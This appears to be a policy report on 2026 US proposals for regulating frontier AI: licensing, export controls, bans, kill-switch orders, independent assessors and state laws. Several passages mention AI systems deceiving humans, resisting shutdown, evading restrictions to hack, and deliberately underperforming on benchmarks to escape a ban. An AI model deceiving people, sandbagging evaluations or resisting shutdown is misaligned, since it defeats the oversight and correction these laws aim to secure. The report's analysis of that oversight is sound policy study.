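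Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power, including a rule that the agency may not act on its own assessment of risk, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But if government scientists found that a model could help someone design a pathogen, and the evaluator had missed it, the agency could not act on that finding without first showing that the evaluator was unqualified, compromised or short of time or access. The agency would therefore rely heavily on the evaluator, so Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as the researchers assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat.

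The two plans also treat small developers differently. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare them the paperwork, but would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Beier and MacCarthy reject thresholds based purely on computing power as arbitrary and would cover every provider of a frontier model. Their law would need a precise definition of "frontier", which they don't supply.

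*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, is an early outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a release license would miss. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

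Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Rep. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. Anthropic would indeed be one of the few companies with the staff to comply easily. That is a reason to read its definitions carefully, but it doesn't mean the four risks are unreal.

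### The Anthropic withdrawal and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, the executive branch controlled the release of two companies' models without a licensing law. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the consulting firm FGS Global (2026) calls a compromise between officials who wanted mandatory safety reviews and those who wanted faster AI development. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a process for developers to ask voluntarily whether an unreleased model fell under the framework.

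Section 3(c) says that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section still creates a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models completely because US export law can treat access by a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, and a chatbot company can't easily check every user's nationality.

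On June 26, the department cleared Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations, according to Stratfor. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Fable 5, so the intervention probably changed the product, and much faster than a bad benchmark score would have.

Also on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release.

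As a licensing system, the arrangement lacked a public standard for developers to meet, a deadline for decisions and a published route of appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Other developers therefore could not learn what had worried officials about Fable 5, and buyers had no test result to use.

Critics from different political camps described the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" approval system. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) took the delay of GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included the complaint that this was the worst kind of licensing because it was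 arbitrary and came after release.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that if decisions are secret, an official could favor one company by approving its model and holding back a rival's without giving a reason. It is especially concerned because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Defense Department decision. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review. It regards the FRONTIER Act, which would license assessors and allow emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such a law.

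The administration points to the order's text, which makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. It used separate export-control powers against Anthropic, citing security. This accurately describes the legal form, and OpenAI formally agreed to limit its launch. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence that the program was voluntary in practice.

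The choice of reviewers is also a problem. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) had warned in May that a review run by intelligence officials and shaped by industry executives would not be independent, and that it would focus on national security and leave out questions such as privacy and the reliability of information. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model could pass it and still give patients wrong answers.

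Beier and MacCarthy argue that if Congress writes a licensing law, it should hold export orders to the same standards as licenses. They warn that if the president can still remove a model through export controls, a developer that has passed its audit and received its license can lose access to the market the next day.

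## Prohibition proposals: bans, pauses and shutdown orders

Export controls kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days in 2026. Some members of Congress want bans that would last much longer, and one bill would ban a kind of AI permanently. A prohibition applies regardless of a model's test results, but officials still have to establish some fact before a ban applies, and that fact differs from bill to bill.

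| Trigger | Bill | What it would forbid | What officials would have to establish | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Superintelligent AI, and any system with a listed warning trait | What the system can do | Introduced, September 2026 |
| Country of origin | Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) | Trade in AI with China, and AI development there by US companies | Where the technology came from | Introduced, January 2025; no further by June 2026 |
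| Type of user | GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Some companion chatbots for minors | The user's age, and whether the product is a companion | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee, spring 2026 |
| Emergency | AI Kill Switch Act | Running a model in defiance of an emergency order | That the model could cause a catastrophe | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

All four bills will expire in early January unless they become law first, as will S. 2938, which would ban deployment by developers that refuse to take part in government testing.

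### Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321 shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The bill would stop US developers from advancing AI capabilities within China and ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of AI technology to China, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

This bill would ban Chinese models regardless of their test results. A school could not use DeepSeek V4 Pro as an inexpensive math tutor, however well the model did in CAISI's math tests. An American model with equally poor security could still be sold.

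Origin is usually easier to establish than safety, but some cases are hard. Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese model, retrains it on its own data and sells it under a new name. Officials would need a rule for how much retraining makes a model American, and they might need the company's training records to apply it. Senator Bill Cassidy's S. 1638 is much narrower and would only stop federal contractors from using certain AI applications from countries of concern in their government work.

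### Chatbots for minors

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal sponsor the GUARD Act, which would require people to create an account and prove their age to use a chatbot. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users verified their ages, and bar minors from some "AI companion" systems, which act as a friend or partner. The bill would also forbid chatbots that encourage certain kinds of content, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, according to RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026).

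This moves the measurement problem from the model to the user. If a service estimates ages from photographs and misclassifies 5% of both minors and adults, then among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, it would admit 5 minors and shut out 45 adults. Checking identity documents would reduce the errors, but users would lose their anonymity. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, wrote the RealClearWire article. He worries that someone in an abusive relationship would be less willing to ask a chatbot for advice, and he argues that the content rules violate the First Amendment.

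Ambrose (2026) says in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks and blanket bans were ineffective on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act is closer to this approach because it would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent. Published tests could help those parents choose a chatbot, though teenagers with phones can pick one without consulting them. MLCommons already grades models on hazards that include self-harm.

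In June, the House passed a package of child-safety bills that would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI. Several senators called the package "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Congress has yet to decide whether minors need a warning or a ban.

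### Emergency shutdown orders

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Homeland Security Department, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

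These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut the system down completely. The department could start with milder measures, such as slowing the model or limiting access. Companies would also report certain incidents and keep the model's weights and activity records for investigators.

A company that ignores a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it could pay the fine for some time if it thought the model was worth it.

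An official acting in an emergency will often have poor evidence, but a mistaken emergency order does less harm than a mistaken permanent ban. If the department slows a harmless model for two days, it can lift the order once it discovers the mistake. The FRONTIER Act would also allow emergency orders.

A kill switch helps only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A shutdown order also can't reach every downloaded copy of a model such as GLM-5.2.

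### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on September 3, 2026 that would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. They introduced it on September 23.

The definition appears to have changed between those dates. In Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. On that reading, a system that only matched human performance would be legal. Both versions also ban systems able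 to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill reaches much further by also banning systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, including inside a company. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

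The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years, and a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, the bill would impose a licensing system on advanced models not covered by the ban. Companies would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

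Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The September 3 summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty" and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason notes that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so an engineer could go to prison for an unintentional violation.

Sanders and Casar say companies have already shown that they can't control their models. Besides the OpenAI breach, their announcement cites hacking by AI systems from Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also cites the companies' promises, such as Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would "pause the scaling" of its models if they outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar say that neither Anthropic nor the other companies that made such promises have taken meaningful steps to honor them. An auditor could check whether that is true,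 but publishing the findings would not stop a company from continuing as before.

### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

On the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But when Epoch AI tested the model on its own staff's work a month later, none of the outputs was good enough to use without revision. In a prosecution under the ban, the government could cite Brockman's statement and the defense could cite Epoch's results.

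Neither piece of evidence is a proper test of the legal definition, which would need a comparison with people in many fields. Suppose the government compares a system with people in 20 domains and counts "most" as more than half:

| Comparison group | Domains in which the system wins | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 18 of 20 | Yes |
| Working professionals | 11 of 20 | Yes |
| Working professionals, with three math domains that it wins merged into one | 9 of 18 | No |
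| The best experts | 4 of 20 | No |

The system is the same in all four rows. Someone has to choose the people and the list of domains, and that person can largely decide the verdict.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. If skilled programmers solved half the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 would be below human level with a standard harness and above it with Claude Code. The "easily be modified" wording would cover that case, since switching harnesses is easy. But assessors would then have to look for every easy change that might improve a model, including retraining.

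Developers usually want high scores on public rankings, but under this law they would want low ones. The system in the second row of the table would become legal if it lost a single domain, which would leave it with 10 wins out of 20. Its developer could train it to do badly at poetry, or give it too small a budget to finish some of the tasks. The law might also discourage developers from making a harmless model more accurate across many subjects.

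No one can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Assessors would have to test for parts of that ability, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, and estimate whether those parts together would be enough to do it.

The precursor traits are easier to test one at a time, but current models may already have them. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, concludes that by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It may spare weaker ones, but that doesn't rebut Schlangen's point about the strongest.

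METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard even one trait could be to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI caused more than half of the increase, it alone made progress at least 50% faster, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerated. The court would probably also have to order Anthropic to produce the evidence that the company kept out of METR's public version.

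The training threshold for the pause is far easier to apply, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to learn from 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ to learn from 17 trillion, which is above it. But the two models would probably be almost equally capable, and a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

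### Whether a permanent ban is worth it

Supporters can accept all these faults in the tests and argue that they are a reason for a ban. Suppose a system has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs *L*, and otherwise brings benefits worth *B*. A ban that prevents the catastrophe is the better choice if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the harm from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the benefits, a ban makes sense once the catastrophe's probability, *p*, exceeds about 0.1%. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk that size would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and if the catastrophe is irreversible, even one failure would be unacceptable.

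Several AI researchers and engineers hold similar views. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, in a statement quoted in an earlier bill on data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

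Opponents think this argument understates the benefits of AI and overstates how much harm a US ban would prevent. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Development abroad affects the calculation even more. If other countries built the same system anyway and a US ban removed only a tenth of the risk, *p* would have to exceed about 1%, instead of 0.1%, to justify a ban. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*, and a tenfold change in the threshold could easily change the conclusion.

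Sanders replies that the United States and China can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but its domestic ban would take effect without them. Some people who favor slowing down would want the agreements first. Earlier in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei said much the same about slowing down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

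The bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would have to define it.

Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he opposes this ban. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), his response to the September 3 announcement, calls the ban too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He fears that authoritarians could game the rules, which is plausible when the choice of comparison group can decide the verdict. He also thinks a permanent, unilateral ban would leave the United States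 behind.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would allow more powerful systems only if their developers could show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient control and oversight. Today this rule might stop the same models as a ban, given METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. But a developer could satisfy Aguirre's rule with better evidence, whereas only Congress could lift the permanent ban.

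## Bills that make outside assessment the rule

Aguirre's rule would need an independent authority able to judge a developer's evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have the government license private organizations to do that job and would make the largest AI companies hire one. Other bills and state laws give outside assessors a smaller role.

### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to reach it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the FRONTIER Act as a descendant of this idea. The bill calls its licensed assessors independent verification organizations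 (IVOs).

Supporters expect private assessors to keep up with AI better than an agency would. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains an earlier draft of the bill and calls these assessors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King adds that slow or incompetent assessors would lose customers. But those customers are the companies under review, and they may prefer assessors that ask few questions.

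The threat of losing the license is supposed to prevent this. Suppose an assessor has *N* clients that all pay the same fee. If a harsh report makes the client leave with probability *q*, honesty costs the assessor an average of *q* fees. If the government catches a softened report with probability *r* and revokes the license, softening costs *rN* fees. Honesty pays only if

*r* > *q*/*N*.

If a harsh report loses the client half the time, an assessor with ten clients will stay honest when the government catches more than 5% of softened reports. With two clients, the figure is 25%. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on a "handful of companies", so most IVOs would have very few clients.

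There may also be too few assessors to form a market. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that independent private assurance does not yet exist and will take time to develop. The advocacy group wants the government to do the assessments first and hand them over gradually.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its five original cosponsors include Franklin and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

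The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion weights passes that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

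| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety policy, pass it to an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO |

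A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never need an IVO. It wouldn't count as a large developer either, so it wouldn't need the annual audit. If it used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a release report. Its main duty would be to report incidents. King would apply the top tier to any developer that meets either threshold.

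The Commerce Department could raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If a new training method needed only a fifth as much computation, a model as capable as one just above the threshold could be trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. King suggests letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it, and covering any model that scores high enough on certain benchmarks. The second change would cover efficient models, but it would give developers a reason to make their models score low on those benchmarks.

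### Following a policy and having a good one

The bill requires two outside checks. In the annual audit, an outsider determines whether a large developer has followed its own published safety policy. An IVO judges whether a very large developer's policy and practices are good enough.

Suppose a company promises to test its models once a year for help with biological weapons. If the company ran the test, an auditor can report that it complied. An IVO would also have to ask whether once a year is enough for a company that releases a new model every few months. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these policies, so a company could not pass its audit by promising nothing.

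An auditor's question is much easier to answer than the IVO's. The auditor can use records to check whether a test took place, and two competent auditors should usually agree. The IVO has to decide whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

Suppose a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If an IVO puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, the expected loss is $20 billion and the IVO should approve the company's precautions. At 4%, the expected loss is $40 billion, which exceeds the benefits, so the IVO should find the precautions inadequate. METR found Anthropic's evidence about its models' aims far from adequate, and an IVO can't tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance with evidence like that.

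The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the same model brought $50 billion in benefits, a 4% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, even though many of the victims might never have used it.

### A report's first month

An IVO would have to report at least every six months. The bill sets these latest dates for each step:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |
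| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it has fixed, or will fix, the problems |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the department, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

Because the department receives the report on day 0, the developer can't get the IVO to soften it before the government sees it. OpenAI, by contrast, could comment on a draft of the Hugging Face report before publication.

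The developer could still redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction, and the department would have 30 days to decide whether the law allowed it. This check would catch a company that hid embarrassing facts by claiming secrecy, but it might not have changed METR's November review of Anthropic much, since details that could speed up a competitor's research may well be trade secrets.

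The developer would not have to publish the IVO's opinion on its fixes, or the supplemental report that an IVO must send within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Commerce Department's copies would be exempt from public records requests. A customer could therefore rely on a favorable report for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

A bad report would not stop a developer from selling its models. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing the reporting deadlines or misleading the department. The maximum fine is about a fifth of the average daily revenue of the smallest company that counts as very large. But the bill sets no fine for safety measures that an IVO finds inadequate. The department would write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", though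 that phrase may refer only to the assessors. Apart from any such rules, the pressure to improve would come from customers, insurers and courts, or from an emergency order if the risk was urgent enough.

The first report could also be years away. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, the department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. If the department issued it in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029, and the first reports might not appear until the middle of that year. An administration that disliked the law could delay this part of it indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

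### Access, payment and immunity

The FRONTIER Act would give assessors much more access than they usually get now. An IVO would have access to any unredacted records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for its work, and it would have to report any significant limits on that access. Its assessment would cover models that a developer used only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

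The department could license an IVO only after finding it independent of the AI industry. The IVO would disclose its funding and check its staff for conflicts of interest. The annual auditor would not need a license. However, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

Each developer would still choose and pay its own assessor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there. But the department could order a second assessment to check the first, which was a useful part of that reform. It could also revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception would give an IVO a strong reason to write down its doubts, and perhaps to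 recommend every precaution it can think of.

The bill would largely shield the IVO from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Nobody could sue it for damage to property. People who suffered serious injuries, and the families of those who died, could sue only for willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

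Without some protection, there might be no IVOs, because a small organization could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe and might not find an insurer to cover one. But the immunity is broad enough to protect a careless IVO. Its only reason to be more careful would be the risk of losing its license and reputation, and the earlier calculation shows how weak the threat to its license could be. The bill gives developers no immunity, so victims could still sue them.

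### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, but before that order was issued, no court could review the provisional one except on constitutional claims.

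A provisional order could have kept Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, as export controls did, without any court reviewing it. The secretary would have had to give Congress the preliminary reasons within three days, but would not have had to publish the order.

Under the bill, these orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. This partly answers Beier and MacCarthy's complaint that export controls could undo a license overnight. An administration could still use export controls if it gave another reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival, and a court might have to decide which reason was real.

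### From the June draft to the bill

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft covered AI education, research funding and fraud as well as safety assessments.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on the development of AI models | Rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
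| How long | Three years | No end date |
| CAISI | $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 | No provision |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | No protection |

Most criticism of the draft concerned its preemption of state laws. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. A safety group also objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

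The narrower bill won over several critics. According to King, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, also had doubts about the draft, but praised the bill's auditing rules and narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases, while asking for further changes. Obernolte says the bill would give developers clear rules without undermining innovation. King likes the bill because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date.

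Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations of the law. The bill would let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its safety policy might have no incident to report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay critical of the bill, points out that an employee who did use the channel could still lose their job for it. According to the essay, the June draft had covered this problem well.

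The preemption dispute is partly about timing. Supporters want one national standard because a developer can't easily make a different model for each state, and even similar state laws can require duplicate reports. This argument is good once the national standard is in force. But preemption appears to begin as soon as the bill becomes law, while the federal audits would start a year later and the IVO assessments probably later still. A state might have to stop requiring audits before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the first IVO reports were due.

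A second problem is that the wording leaves unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. King takes this to mean new state laws, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsor's summary lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would override. In return, a state attorney general could sign up to receive the confidential reports and sue developers under the federal law.

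King says the bill is before two House committees, and it will expire in early January unless it becomes law. The SAFE AI Act, a newer plan, is at an even earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on November 19. Its sponsors are Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. With only weeks left in this Congress, they will almost certainly have to pursue it in the next one.

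### A safe harbor for matching the safest developer

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed a bill that would offer a safe harbor from liability under state law for models that match the safest current practice in each category of risk. CAISI would identify those practices.

Suppose a developer expects state lawsuits to cost it $200 million a year and could match the safest practice for $50 million. Matching it would save the developer $150 million. If another developer then found a better safeguard, CAISI would raise the standard, and the first would have to catch up or lose its protection. CAISI would only have to compare developers, whereas an IVO has the harder job of deciding how safe is safe enough.

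CAISI could, for example, compare how long experts take to break each model's safeguards, as UK AISI has done. A developer whose safeguards broke quickly would then have a financial reason to copy whatever made a rival's stronger.

The reward is only as large as the threat of lawsuits. If the same developer expected to lose just $20 million a year in state courts, it would save money by skipping the safeguards. Plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that a model caused their injuries, so the expected cost could well be low. The incentive could also leave victims with no claim under state law if a protected model caused a disaster that the best current practice failed to prevent.

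A standard based on the safest current practice can also be too low. If every model's safeguards failed within 10 minutes, the developer with the best safeguards would still qualify for the safe harbor. It would then gain little from further safety work except by making its rivals spend more. If it expected those rivals to respond and force it to spend more in turn, all the developers might prefer to leave the standard where it was. They could do this more easily if there were only a few companies to watch.

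CAISI would also have to decide what counts as a match. Two equally safe models will rarely get the same test score, so if a model had to equal the top score, some developers would miss out on protection through bad luck. If CAISI allowed too wide a margin, less safe models would qualify. Some developers also can't copy certain practices. OpenAI can ban the accounts of people who attack its safeguards, for example, but a developer can't do that to someone who has downloaded its model.

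### California, Illinois and Virginia

California already has a law on IVOs, SB 813. The legislature passed it on August 30, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. It takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Developers would not have to hire an IVO. An IVO could accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

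A developer might still want an assessment in case someone sued it. SB 813 makes an audit under one of the standards the state identifies relevant, but not decisive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This protection is much weaker than Liccardo's safe harbor and gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but it is probably fairer to victims, who could still argue that the audit missed something.

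California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety policies and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers to undergo outside audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Virginia's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) leads only to a study and imposes no requirements on developers.

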